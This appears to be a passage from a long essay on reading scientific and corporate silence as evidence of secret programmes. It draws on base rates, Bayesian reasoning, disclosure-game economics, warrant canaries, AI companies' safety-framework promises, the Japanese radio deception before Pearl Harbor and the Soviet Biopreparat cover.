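The Scholarly Kitchen's *The 1% of Scientific Outputs* (2014), a post on a publishing blog, objected that Scopus often splits one person into several records, which can create gaps that never happened. One check of more than 1,000 records found over 700 with this fault. Ioannidis and colleagues had anticipated the problem and examined twenty records with gaps by hand. They were satisfied that fifteen of the researchers did have gaps, but the other five had names too common to be sure.

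The post's objection to using calendar years is stronger. An author with papers in January 2009 and December 2010 counts as publishing continuously, while one with papers in February 2009 and January 2011 has a blank year, although both waited 23 months. Counting the months since the last paper, as Solow's test does, avoids this problem. Gaps also look rarer than they are because Scopus includes letters and editorials, so a scientist could stop reporting results and still appear every year.

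### The decline of publishing by American companies

Scientific publishing by companies has followed a long downward trend. Arora and colleagues took 4,608 publicly traded American companies that did research and development and held at least one patent, and matched them to 452,297 scientific articles from 1980 to 2006 with at least one company employee as an author. Over that period, the average yearly number of articles per publishing company fell by about 60%, while the average number of patents doubled.

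Part of the fall came from newer companies that had never published much. To remove their effect, Arora and his co-authors compared each company with its own past. Companies that were already publishing in the early 1980s cut their output by about 25% a decade, from about 19 papers a year to about 14. IBM's papers fell from 1,212 in 1992 to 602 in 2006, while its patents rose from 853 to 3,626.

A decline of a quarter in ten years is less than 3% a year, so it cannot explain why a company would suddenly stop publishing. But if a company averaged four papers a year a decade ago, an analyst might now expect three, which raises the Poisson chance of a year with no papers from 1.8% to 5%.

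The companies may have been doing less science or hiding more of it. Arora and his co-authors thought secrecy was unlikely to be the main cause. If it were, they argued, companies would have held back applied work first, because it is the most commercially sensitive. But the decline was steepest in high-impact journals, which they took to contain mostly basic research, and almost absent in low-impact ones. This argument is not conclusive because, as they acknowledge in a footnote, a company that has already patented an applied result loses little by publishing it.

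The prices that companies paid for one another are better evidence. A buyer who planned to keep a laboratory's work secret would still pay for its scientific ability. But in a sample of 26,884 acquisitions, the premium for a strong publication record was large in the earlier years and close to zero in the later ones. Research's share of corporate research and development spending also fell, from 28% in 1985 to 21% in 2009, according to the National Science Foundation. Companies may have become somewhat more secretive, but most of the drop in papers probably happened because they did less research.

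The trend has since changed. A chapter in Shvadron (2024), *Essays on Corporate Science and Firms' Interactions with Academia*, written with Arora, Belenzon and two others, extends the data to 2021. It reports that the decline in publishing relative to sales had largely halted, and that publishing picked up across all industries from 2018. The increase was concentrated in fields such as artificial intelligence, quantum computing and robotics, while papers on telecommunications, semiconductors and nanotechnology declined. A base rate from the 1990s would therefore have misled anyone judging an AI laboratory in 2020.

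An analyst who takes a base rate from one publication index and counts a company's papers in another may also find a drop that never occurred. When *DISCERN 2.0* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023) switched to a larger index and improved the matching of papers to companies, its preliminary count for 1980 to 2015 rose from 582,107 papers to 762,412.

### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is the set of past cases from which an analyst takes a base rate. Ioannidis and his co-authors classified random samples of 10,000 authors with unbroken records and 10,000 without. The resulting percentages can be used to estimate how common unbroken records were in different groups.

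| Group | Authors who published every year, 1996–2011, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| All authors | 9.9 |
| Universities | 13 |
| Government | 14 |
| Industry | 2.3 |
| Mathematics and physics | 27 |
| Medical research | 16 |
| Computer science and electrical engineering | 7.1 |
| Social sciences | 2.6 |
| Europe | 16 |
| North America | 14 |
| Asia-Pacific | 7.8 |

Between 12% and 20% of authors with gaps could not be classified, so most of these rates are somewhat too high, but the differences are large. An academic was nearly six times as likely as an industrial researcher to publish every year. A year without publications is therefore much weaker evidence of anything unusual at a company than at a university.

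Trends in companies' output also differ by country. *The Evolution of Corporate Science in Europe* (Raga Espinosa and Llopis, 2025) cites studies that found growing output from Canadian industrial firms between 1980 and 2005, and from French firms in several sectors. Pharmaceutical companies were among the exceptions in France, but in the American data they were among the few whose total output rose. Someone using "pharmaceutical companies" as a reference class would need to know which country's companies it included.

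Researchers' reasons for not publishing vary between fields. In *Extent, Awareness and Perception of Dissemination Bias in Qualitative Research*, 32.5% of researchers named rejection by journals as an important reason, compared with the median of 6% across the medical surveys. The surveys asked different questions, which may explain some of the gap, but an analyst should not assume that the medical percentages apply to a physics laboratory.

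A narrower reference class resembles the case more closely but contains fewer examples. If only four quantum-computing companies with government contracts have ever gone silent for a year, each one moves the base rate by 25 percentage points. When choosing a class, it makes sense to start with the features that most affect publishing, such as who pays for the work, who owns the results and what earns a scientist promotion. The analyst should choose the class before she calculates anything, or she may settle on the one that gives the answer she expected. If two or three classes seem equally reasonable, she can run the calculation with each and report the range.

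### Weighing several explanations together

Bayes' rule extends easily to more than two hypotheses. If H₁, H₂ and so on are explanations that cover every possibility without overlapping, and E is a new observation, then

P(Hᵢ | E) = P(E | Hᵢ) × P(Hᵢ) / Σⱼ P(E | Hⱼ) × P(Hⱼ)

The denominator sums over all the explanations. In practice, the analyst multiplies each explanation's base rate by how well it predicts the observation, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

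Suppose she has found 100 comparable silences, of which 70 were caused by commercial secrecy, 25 by ordinary lapses such as dead ends and departures, and 5 by hidden state programmes. These figures and the probabilities that follow are illustrative. She then learns that the whole laboratory she is studying went silent in the same month. She thinks a state programme would cause such an abrupt halt 80% of the time, commercial secrecy 30%, and an ordinary lapse 20%, since laboratories sometimes close overnight.

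| Explanation | Past silences | Chance of an abrupt halt | Silences with an abrupt halt | Share of abrupt halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial secrecy | 70 | 0.3 | 21 | 70% |
| Ordinary lapse | 25 | 0.2 | 5 | 17% |
| State programme | 5 | 0.8 | 4 | 13% |
| Total | 100 | | 30 | 100% |

The abrupt halt raises the probability of a state programme from 5% to 13%. It fits that explanation far better than either of the others, but a state programme is still the least likely of the three because commercial secrecy started out fourteen times as common. Even if a state programme always caused an abrupt halt, the probability would be only 5 in 31, or 16%. A state programme would become more likely than not only if fewer than 5 of the 95 innocent silences shared the observed feature.

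Ruling out one innocent explanation may only make another more likely. Suppose she had learned instead that the laboratory was still fully staffed and funded. She would expect that in 90% of cases of commercial secrecy or a state programme, but in only 10% of ordinary lapses. The probability of commercial secrecy would rise to 90% and that of a state programme only to 6%, because evidence that a silence is deliberate does little to show who ordered it.

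The figure of 5 past programmes may also be too low, because a programme that nobody discovered would be recorded as something else. If 5 of the 25 apparent lapses were hidden programmes, the base rate would be 10%, and the abrupt halt would raise the probability to 24%.

### Programmes without precedent

One might object that base rates are useless in the cases that matter most, because some programmes have no precedent. No country had built an atomic bomb when Flerov wrote to Stalin, so he could not have looked up how often missing fission papers meant a bomb programme.

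Even if the suspected programme would be the first of its kind, the analyst can still estimate how often an innocent silence looks like this one, because laboratories have gone quiet for ordinary reasons many times before. She has no single defensible prior for the programme itself, but she can use a range.

Past cases help to set the range for the prior probability even if none of them involved a programme. Suppose 100 similar silences all turned out to be innocent. The true rate of hidden programmes could still be 3%, because at that rate the chance of seeing none in 100 cases is about 5%. A wider class, such as all secret military research, might give a higher figure, and so might a government's new and urgent interest in the field. Say the analyst settles on a range of 1% to 20%. In the worked example, an abrupt halt had a probability of 0.8 with a state programme and 26/95, or 0.27,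 without one, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.9. If the mix of innocent causes stays the same, the posterior probability of a state programme runs from 3% to 42%. She cannot say which figure in that range is right, but a state programme is less likely than not throughout it.

She can also work backwards from the decision. Let t be the probability at which some action becomes worthwhile, and L the likelihood ratio. The break-even prior is the prior that the observation would raise to exactly t:

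p* = t / (t + L × (1 − t))

Suppose she would announce that a programme probably exists only if the posterior were at least 50%. The break-even prior is then about 25%, and her whole range is below that, so she should not announce it. But if an inquiry would cost a tenth of what an early warning would save, it is worthwhile at a posterior of 10%, which corresponds to a break-even prior of 3.7%. To decide whether to open one, she and her colleagues need only agree on whether the prior is above or below 3.7%, which is easier than agreeing on a number.

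They may still disagree, because 3.7% falls inside the range. If so, they could look for a cheaper inquiry. An inquiry that cost a fiftieth of what it might save would have a break-even prior of 0.7%, so it would be worth carrying out at any prior in the range.

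## Silence as a choice and what it reveals

Silence is often deliberate, but reasoning from base rates treats it as something that happens to a laboratory now and then. A company with test results can publish or withhold them, knowing that outsiders will draw conclusions either way. Economists have studied this choice since the early 1980s, mostly in the context of sellers and buyers, and their models show how much silence reveals when the silent party has information it could disclose.

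### Why silence can mean the worst

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller may print the number on the box, print something vaguer such as "at least three apples", or leave the box blank. He can't lie, because buyers will count the apples when they get home.

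Suppose every number is equally likely and buyers assume that a blank box holds the average, 50. Any seller with more than 50 apples will then print the number. Only boxes with 50 or fewer will stay blank, so a blank box will hold about 25 on average, and buyers who realise this will pay for only 25. Sellers with 26 to 50 apples now gain by labelling too, which brings the average down to about 12. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only empty boxes are left blank. By the same logic, buyers will take "at least six apples" to mean exactly six.

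Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he will conceal something only if the buyer's opinion ends up at least as high as the full facts would justify. If it were sometimes higher, it would be too high on average, which cannot happen to a buyer who understands the salesman's strategy. So it is never higher, and the salesman gains nothing by concealing data. A similar averaging argument prevented the analyst from treating both silence and publication as grounds for suspicion. Milgrom called the buyer's attitude extreme skepticism, because the buyer assumes that the salesman withholds only very unfavourable information.

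This argument holds only if outsiders know that a laboratory has the information and follow the reasoning through every step. The laboratory must also be able to prove what it says without giving anything up, and must want outsiders to think as well of it as possible. Under these conditions, a laboratory that could show it had stopped some dangerous line of work, but did not, would in effect have admitted that the work continued. Milgrom himself identified one weak point, which is that the buyer in his model can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested that later work might drop that assumption.

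### Disclosure costs

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unravelling stops partway if disclosure is costly. The cost might be an auditor's fee or the help that a published result gives to competitors. Kevin Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of teaching notes from Stanford, gives a simplified version. Let x be the value of what a company knows and c the cost of revealing it. The company speaks only if x is above some threshold T, and at the threshold it must gain exactly as much from speaking as from silence:

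T − c = E(x | x ≤ T)

The right side is the average value of x among companies below the threshold, which outsiders will assume for a silent one. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, that average is T/2, and the equation gives T = 2c. With a cost of 0.1, companies below 0.2 stay silent, and outsiders value a silent company at 0.1. A company that knows it is worth 0.15 accepts this lower valuation because speaking would leave it with 0.05 after the cost. Once the cost reaches 0.5, no company speaks, so outsiders learn nothing from silence.

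Smith thinks costs are the more likely explanation when managers clearly have the information. For example, companies often black out parts of contracts they have to file with American regulators, and managers sometimes refuse to give amounts, places or dates on conference calls.

### The chance that there is nothing to report

Managers also withhold information that would cost the company nothing to reveal, such as earnings forecasts that would move the share price without changing the company's later earnings. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, argued that they do so because investors cannot be sure a manager has any news. A manager who has none cannot prove it, so one with bad news can keep quiet and pass for uninformed.

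Dye's threshold is easy to derive when values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Let q be the chance that a party has nothing to report, and suppose that informed parties stay silent below T. A share q of all parties are silent because they know nothing, and their average value is 1/2. A further share (1 − q) × T know something below T and hide it, and their average value is T/2. The average value behind a silence is therefore

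E(x | silence) = [q × 1/2 + (1 − q) × T × T/2] / [q + (1 − q) × T]

A party whose value is exactly T must be indifferent between speaking and staying silent, so this average has to equal T. Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

(1 − q) × T² + 2q × T − q = 0

The positive root is

T = (√q − q) / (1 − q) = √q / (1 + √q)

If q, the share of parties with nothing to report, is 0.25, its square root is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.5/1.5, or 1/3. A third of the remaining 75%, which is another quarter of all parties, are then hiding bad news, so half of the silent parties are hiding it. In general, the share of parties that stay silent is √q, and the share of silent parties that are hiding bad news is 1 − √q.

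| Chance of nothing to report (q) | Silent below | Parties that stay silent | Silences that hide something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 4% | 0.17 | 20% | 80% |
| 25% | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 64% | 0.44 | 80% | 20% |

Unravelling is the limiting case in which q, the share of parties with nothing to report, is zero. Even if only one party in a hundred has nothing to report, nine others can conceal their news by staying silent too. An analyst who estimates only the rate of innocent silences will therefore miss how concealers respond to that rate, since a source can suppress better news when it is more plausible that it has nothing to say.

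Rappoport (2025) generalises this in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*. He defines what it means for one observer to expect more evidence from a source than another does, and shows that the first will be more sceptical, whatever the source discloses, if and only if this condition holds. So a large laboratory with a steady stream of experiments deserves less benefit of the doubt than a small one. In the table, a silence is worth 0.17 when outsiders are 96% sure that the source knows something, and 0.44 when they are 36% sure.

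Outside news can sometimes reveal that someone has been hiding information. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, considered what happens when investors learn of bad news independently. Suppose a company knows that its value is 0.3 and stays silent because, with q at 0.25, investors will assume 0.33. Then a report from elsewhere lowers their estimate to 0.2. The company now gains by revealing the 0.3, but doing so shows that it had been withholding the figure. Similarly, if a laboratory produces finished work within days of a rival's announcement, it had very probably been holding the work back.

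### When the best results are the ones withheld

In all of these models, the party with the best news speaks. A laboratory may have the opposite incentive. Szilard wanted Fermi's measurement on carbon kept secret because it was good news for anyone who hoped to build a reactor.

According to Smith, the direction depends largely on what competitors can do with the information. A company that has found a cheaper way to make its product has two reasons to announce it, since the news impresses investors and may persuade rivals to produce less. But news of strong demand for a whole class of products attracts rivals, and the better the news, the more it costs to reveal. Verrecchia's model assumes that disclosure costs the same whatever the news, and Smith notes that economists often criticise it for this. In 1990 Alfred Wagenhofer found that a company facing both pressures may disclose only middling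 news, hiding bad news from investors and the best news from competitors.

The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from any real laboratory. Suppose a laboratory has no result to report in a given period with probability 0.25. Otherwise it has a result whose importance is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and it publishes everything except the top fifth. The chance of silence is

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.40

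and the chance that a silence conceals a major result is

0.15 / 0.40 = 0.375

Before the silence, the chance that the laboratory had a major result was 15%. A major result always leads to silence here, while anything else does so only 29% of the time (0.25/0.85), so the likelihood ratio is about 3.4. Silence is now good news about the laboratory's work. Given silence, the work's expected value is 0.65 if we count a period without a result as average, as Dye's model does, compared with 0.33 in Dye's case with the same q.

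An analyst who mistakes the laboratory's motive can therefore draw the opposite of the correct conclusion. She will also be wrong if she assumes the laboratory has one motive when it has two. If it also withholds the worst third of its results, as in Wagenhofer's model, it is silent 65% of the time and is concealing a major result in only 23% of those cases.

The top fifth is an assumption here, whereas Dye derived his threshold from the parties' incentives. A laboratory that expected outsiders to reason this way might publish something harmless to fill the gap, and outsiders could then infer less from its remaining silences.

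### How people read silence in practice

People are less suspicious of silence than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a laboratory test of unravelling. A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it to a receiver, who then guessed the number. Senders could not lie. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high. If unravelling were complete, silence would always mean a 1. Instead, senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, and many receivers guessed too high when the sender stayed silent.

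Jin and colleagues also asked the players what they believed. Senders predicted the receivers' guesses accurately on average, and how much they withheld depended strongly on those predictions. Receivers acted on their beliefs too, but many believed silence was better news than it was. They made this mistake when they did not get repeated feedback, so practice with feedback may correct it. Someone who watches for secret programmes gets hardly any feedback, since years may pass before she learns whether she was right about even one of them.

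Film studios provide evidence from outside the laboratory. They usually show a film to critics before it opens, and when they don't, the trade calls it a cold opening. *To Review or Not to Review?* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2012) compared 1,303 widely released films and found that cold opening was associated with 10–30% more revenue at the American box office. The full dataset, described in *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2013), has 1,414 films from 2000 to 2009, of which studios opened 163 cold. The comparison adjusts for critics' ratings (which appear a few days late for cold-opened films), budget, advertising, number of cinemas, stars and genre. If audiences drew the right inference from missing reviews, the adjusted difference in revenue should be zero.

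| Films released in | Opened cold | Difference in log opening-weekend revenue | Difference in log total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 43 of 778 | 0.059 | 0.123 |
| 2006–2009 | 93 of 525 | 0.301 | 0.386 |
| Whole decade | 136 of 1,303 | 0.204 | 0.292 |

On the log scale, 0.204 corresponds to about 23% more revenue and 0.292 to about 34%. The differences for the early years are not statistically significant. Brown and his co-authors warn that the link may not be causal, because studios choose which films to open cold and may choose the ones that stand to gain from it. A critically acclaimed film would hardly earn more without reviews. However, fans' ratings support the idea that audiences misjudged the lack of reviews. Fans scored cold-opened films unusually low relative to critics' ratings, as one would expect if they had hoped for better films.

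The missing reviews were still informative. On a 0-to-100 ranking of all the films by critics' ratings, the cold-opened ones averaged about 21, well below the midpoint but well above the zero that unravelling predicts. When an audience is forgiving, mediocre films can profit from silence along with terrible ones, so an observer who assumes the worst from every silence will usually be too harsh.

Studios were slow to take advantage. If moviegoers drew no inference from missing reviews, a studio could gain by opening every below-average film cold, or about half of its films. Studios opened 6% of films cold up to 2005 and 18% afterwards. The 2013 paper explains this with a model in which people follow the chain of reasoning for only a few steps. It estimates that moviegoers reason about as many steps ahead as subjects in laboratory experiments, while studios behaved as if moviegoers were much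 shrewder. The increase after 2005 suggests that studios were learning.

A source can also mislead by choosing what to show. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) gave senders N pieces of evidence about an underlying state and let them disclose up to K. They ran six versions of the experiment, with K at 1 or 3 and N at K, 10 or 50. When N equalled K, senders could disclose everything but often hid unfavourable evidence. When they had more evidence than they could show, they mostly selected the most favourable pieces and did little hiding beyond that. Receivers became more sceptical as N grew but remained too optimistic in all six versions. They made errors of similar size about hidden and selected evidence, but selection misled them more overall because it was far more common.

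A laboratory can keep publishing and still leave out most of its results. If its results are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and it reports only the best of fifty, the reported result will average 0.98. Farina and colleagues point out that requiring a company to publish a fixed number of results does not solve this, because the company still chooses which ones. When the state was poor, a minority of the senders in their study consistently refused to show strong evidence that would have misled the receiver, so their silence was more honest than what they could have shown.

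Partial disclosure seems to lull people in a related way. In the experiment in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders described something with more than one attribute and could leave attributes out. Senders expected receivers to be more suspicious of missing attributes, particularly when only one was disclosed, but receivers were no more suspicious.

By contrast, *Adaptive Skepticism in the Face of Uncertainty* (Koch, Penczynski and Zhang, 2025) reports that buyers adjusted well, and if anything became more sceptical, when they were uncertain how much verifiable information a seller could draw on. Koch and colleagues suggest that naivety may be less common when something in the situation prompts people to look harder. That could well apply to intelligence analysts, whose job is to be suspicious. Flerov's mistake, if he made one, was giving too little weight to innocent explanations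 for silence, but none of these experiments tested people like him.

### Promises that make silence informative

Concealers in Dye's model can hide because honest parties with nothing to report are silent too. A source can remove that cover by promising to speak on a fixed date even if it has nothing to report. Suppose the promise cuts a company's chance of innocent silence from 25% to 4%, with the remaining cases caused by forgetfulness and broken websites. Under Dye's model, the share of silences that hide something then rises from 50% to 80%.

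A warrant canary is a statement, repeated at regular intervals, that a company has never received a secret government demand for customer data. American authorities can make such demands of internet companies and forbid them to tell anyone, for example with a national security letter, which the FBI can issue without a judge. If a company receives one, it stops publishing the statement, and readers can infer why. Lawyers who favour canaries argue that even if a government can order a company to stay silent, it cannot easily order it to publish a lie. In 2015, however, Australia made it an offence to disclose whether or not a warrant for a journalist's data exists, which rules out a canary for those warrants.

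The forum site Reddit said in its transparency report for 2014 that it had never received a national security letter or any other classified request for user information. The next report, published in March 2016, left that statement out. When users asked about it, the chief executive, Steve Huffman, replied that he had been advised not to say anything one way or the other.

His reply was probably better evidence than the missing sentence, as an invented example shows. Imagine 1,000 companies with canaries, 20 of which receive a secret order in a given year. Of those 20, 18 drop the canary. Another 49 companies, 5% of the rest, let theirs lapse through carelessness or a change of lawyer. Only 18 of the 67 missing canaries, or 27%, therefore reflect a secret order, even though the likelihood ratio is 18. Suppose someone then asks all 67 companies what happened. The 49 without an order have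 good reason to apologise and restore the statement, and all but five do. Of the 23 companies that still refuse to explain, 18, or 78%, have received an order.

Careless lapses make warrant canaries hard to interpret. In 2015 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, and several partners started a website called Canary Watch to track the canaries. They stopped about a year later, after seeing canaries disappear, come back, or miss an update without being able to tell why.

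Even a canary that works may reveal little about the reason for the silence. Riseup, a Seattle collective that provides email to activists, did not renew its quarterly canary in the autumn of 2016, and some users feared that the government was spying on the whole service. In February 2017 Riseup explained that it had received two sealed FBI warrants, one concerning the contact address of an extortion ring that threatened to knock websites offline and the other an account used for ransomware. The canary had lapsed because of a gag order, as some users had inferred, but not because of mass surveillance. Riseup had worded it so broadly that an ordinary criminal investigation was enough to prevent its renewal, and later narrowed the wording.

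AI companies have also promised documents by a certain date. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen of them promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft that February and said it would release a revised version within three months. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, pointed out in May that xAI had let the deadline pass without comment. The company released a new model, Grok 4, in July and published the finished framework on 20 August.

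Without the promise, three months of silence about a policy document would have meant nothing, because companies often revise policies without announcing it. Since xAI had made the promise, an outsider could say on 11 May that it either had no finished framework or had one it was unwilling to publish. Outsiders could not tell which from the silence alone, though the document's arrival in August makes simple delay more likely. If xAI had also promised to explain any delay by the same date, continued silence would have given outsiders more reason to worry, because a company that was merely late could easily have said so.

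## Concealers who expect to be watched

A source that knows outsiders are watching can mask secret work by continuing to produce normal-looking output, so that nobody notices a silence. A laboratory might keep publishing minor papers, and a navy might keep sending radio messages in the name of ships that have left port.

### The arithmetic of masking

In the first worked example, a laboratory with a secret programme fell silent with probability 0.8 and an innocent one with probability 0.2, so silence had a likelihood ratio of 4. Suppose that a laboratory with a programme masks it with probability m, and that a laboratory that masks never falls silent. The chance of silence given a programme drops to 0.8 × (1 − m), and the likelihood ratio becomes

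0.8 × (1 − m) / 0.2 = 4 × (1 − m)

At m = 0.75 the ratio is 1 and silence is worthless as evidence. At m = 0.9 it is 0.4, so silence counts against a programme. A laboratory with something to hide would then take more care to keep publishing than an innocent one does. With the same 10% prior as before, the analyst's estimates are:

| Chance of masking (m) | Likelihood ratio of silence | Probability of a programme after silence | Probability after continued output |
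|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 31% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 18% | 7.7% |
| 0.75 | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 4.3% | 11.3% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 12.2% |

The last column barely exceeds 10%, even when masking is certain. Innocent laboratories usually keep publishing too, so a steady flow of papers is at most weak evidence of a cover.

The rarer innocent silences are, the more masking it takes to neutralise a silence. The break-even value of m is 1 minus the innocent rate divided by the unmasked rate, here 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. If the innocent rate were 2%, it would be 0.975. A halt across a whole field, like the one Flerov noticed, therefore remains good evidence unless the observer is nearly sure that a real programme would have masked it. She does not need to know m exactly. If she thinks 0.5 and 1 are equally likely, she can use their average, 0.75, because the ratio falls linearly as m rises.

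### The Japanese carriers in 1941

On 7 December 1941, aircraft from six Japanese carriers attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor. The carriers had crossed the northern Pacific without transmitting, while radio operators in Japan pretended to be them. In *Catching the Fox Unaware*, Hanyok (2008) reconstructed the plan from intercepted messages, captured documents and interviews with Japanese officers, because the Japanese had destroyed most of their records.

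For decades Japan's navy had planned to keep its main fleet in home waters and wait for the Americans to come. In January 1941 Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto reversed this strategy and began planning to strike first at Hawaii. In April the navy put all its carriers under a single new command. American intelligence missed the change and did not understand the new command, so whenever it lost track of the carriers, home waters seemed the obvious place for them to be.

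Radio was almost the Americans' only source. Japan kept foreign attachés and journalists away from its naval yards and censored its newspapers. American codebreakers had recovered about 4,000 of the roughly 33,000 groups in the main fleet code, and these mostly stood for digits and stock phrases. Analysts therefore relied on direction finding, which gives the bearing of a transmitter, and on traffic analysis, which uses call signs, addresses and message volume to work out who is talking to whom.

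Both became harder in November. On the 1st the Japanese navy changed its call signs. On the 5th Tokyo began addressing all messages to collective call signs instead of individual ships, with the real recipients listed only in the encrypted text. Edwin Layton, the Pacific Fleet's intelligence officer, later described the result as "calls addressed to nobody from nobody". On 1 December the navy changed its call signs again. Layton and Joseph Rochefort, who ran the radio intelligence unit in Hawaii, took the second change as a sign that Japan was preparing for large-scale operations.

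To maintain radio silence, the carriers' crews slid paper between the contacts of their Morse keys or took fuses out of the transmitters. The communications officer of the battleship *Hiei* put his key in a box and used it as a pillow. Tokyo sent orders by one-way broadcast, repeating each message on several frequencies so that no ship had to acknowledge it. Analysts in Hawaii noticed the repeats but wrongly suspected that the Japanese were disguising how much traffic they sent.

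Japanese planners feared that the Americans would infer from a sudden silence that the carriers were on the move. They had learned that summer how closely others were listening. In July two carriers sailed south under radio silence to support the occupation of southern Indochina. One broke the silence near Formosa, and a British station in Hong Kong located it. A Japanese team on board then intercepted the British report.

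The planners therefore prepared false messages to replace the missing traffic. From 8 to 13 November the carrier *Akagi* and several other ships exchanged messages with Tokyo three times a day, which gave the deceivers a pattern to imitate. On 15 November the strike force received new exercise call signs, while shore stations kept using the old ones. The major ships' regular operators had stayed behind at the bases to send the false messages, because a practised listener can recognise an operator by his "fist", his individual way of sending Morse. Other aircraft flew to the airfields the carriers' squadrons had left and kept up the usual radio chatter.

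On 22 November *Akagi* was at anchor in the Kurile Islands. The American station at Cavite, in the Philippines, took a bearing on her call sign that day and placed her far to the south, at Sasebo in Japan. Five days later, a day after she had sailed for Hawaii, the station placed her near Kure. On 7 December, as the first bombs fell, Kimmel's headquarters received another bearing, which put her south of Japan.

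### Why the silence caused so little alarm

The false messages tailed off in the last week, and in his summary for 2 December Layton reported a "complete blank of information on the carriers". Rochefort later recalled great unease about this, but said nobody considered it a bad sign in itself. Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, told Congress in 1946 that seven similar periods of uncertainty had occurred in the previous six months. None had ended in an attack on the United States.

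Seven harmless gaps offer limited reassurance, because even if one such gap in three led to an attack, the chance of seven harmless ones in a row would be (2/3)^7, or about 6%. The earlier gaps may also have been a poor comparison. By December relations with Japan were far worse than in the summer, and according to Hanyok the Japanese had never attempted a radio silence on this scale. American officers discussed that fact at the time but did not pursue what it might mean.

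Layton had another reason to think the carriers were in port. Ships that keep radio silence at sea still need orders, so he expected to see messages addressed to them, and he saw none. This missing trace would have been good evidence in October. But after Tokyo stopped putting individual recipients' call signs on its messages, he was very unlikely to see such an address whether or not the carriers had sailed.

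The false bearings completed the deception. Suppose a carrier in home waters would produce such a bearing 90% of the time, and an absent carrier would appear to produce one 5% of the time because of an error. Each bearing then favours home waters by 18 to 1. If the analyst allows a 30% chance that shore operators are impersonating an absent carrier, the ratio falls to about 3 to 1. More bearings then add very little, because the same operators could fake those too. The Americans heard a dozen false transmissions at most, and Hanyok suggests that the small number may have helped the Japanese, since it gave the Americans no reason to change their minds.

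Layton and Rochefort never accepted that a radio deception had fooled them. Layton argued decades later that Cavite had misidentified *Akagi*'s call sign and that the ship had been silent all along. Hanyok replies that Cavite had identified it correctly, and that none of their reports from before the attack expresses doubt about any bearing. His case is stronger because it rests on what they wrote at the time.

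*A New View of Pearl Harbor* attributes the Americans' ignorance to a shortage of people working on naval codes, rather than to silence or deception. The US Navy had devoted its codebreakers and linguists to Japanese diplomatic messages. The two explanations are compatible, because analysts who could not read the naval messages had to judge them by their call signs, bearings and volume, all of which an operator with a Morse key can fake.

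A third group holds that the strike force broke radio silence and that the Americans tracked it. Robert Stinnett made this claim in his book *Day of Deceit*, and an article from the Independent Institute defends it. The U.S. Naval Cryptologic Veterans Association points out that the navy did not decrypt the Japanese messages he relies on until 1945 and 1946.

At most, Kimmel could have inferred from the silence that the carriers had probably sailed. He could not have known from it that they were heading for Hawaii, because carriers heading south, where the Americans could see other Japanese forces gathering, would have been just as quiet.

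### What masks cost and how they fail

Faking the radio traffic took only some operators, some aircraft and a supply of meaningless text, and the deception had to last only three weeks. One reliable look into the harbours at Kure and Sasebo would have exposed it. The Japanese also listened for signs of alarm in American naval messages and on Honolulu's commercial radio stations, to find out if the deception had failed. A laboratory that wants to hide a programme for years seldom has such a quick way to check whether it has been discovered.

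Harmless papers take more work, because someone has to do the research. A group that used to publish four papers a year must find four a year that reveal nothing about the secret work, while its best people are busy with that work. For a while it can publish its backlog or side projects. This may satisfy an observer who only counts papers, but the sensitive topic will still be missing. Breit's committee let harmless fission papers through in 1940, and Khlopin still noticed that Western papers on fission had almost stopped appearing.

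An analyst can look for such a hole by counting papers on each topic separately, even if the laboratory's total has not changed. But the more topics she checks, the more likely it is that at least one has no papers by chance. With ten topics that average four papers each, that probability is about 17% under a Poisson model.

A cover institution goes further by giving the secret work a legitimate home. The Soviet Union was already breaking the treaty banning biological weapons when it signed it in 1972. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes a top-secret 1971 edict that created Biopreparat, which CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, calls an "ostensibly civilian organization". Biopreparat managed a programme to engineer new strains of disease-causing microbes. A second edict in 1974 promoted biotechnology in Soviet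 medicine, farming and industry, which provided an innocent reason for new laboratories, staff and equipment.

Such a cover costs money and also hinders research. *Barriers to Bioweapons*, a book by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, argues that measures to avoid detection make it harder to produce knowledge, because knowledge has to pass between people. According to a review in ISSF's *Roundtable 9-3*, some Soviet scientists even faked results, but the programme still produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria, so a cover that wastes effort can still hide something dangerous.

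Biopreparat's cover failed because people left. Vladimir Pasechnik defected in 1989 and told British and American officials about it. Alibek says in *Biohazard* that he fled in 1992, after seventeen years in Biopreparat, and gave American officials their first comprehensive picture of it. The military half of the programme stayed better hidden. According to Zilinskas, its documents remain classified and none of its officers has spoken about it except to deny it.

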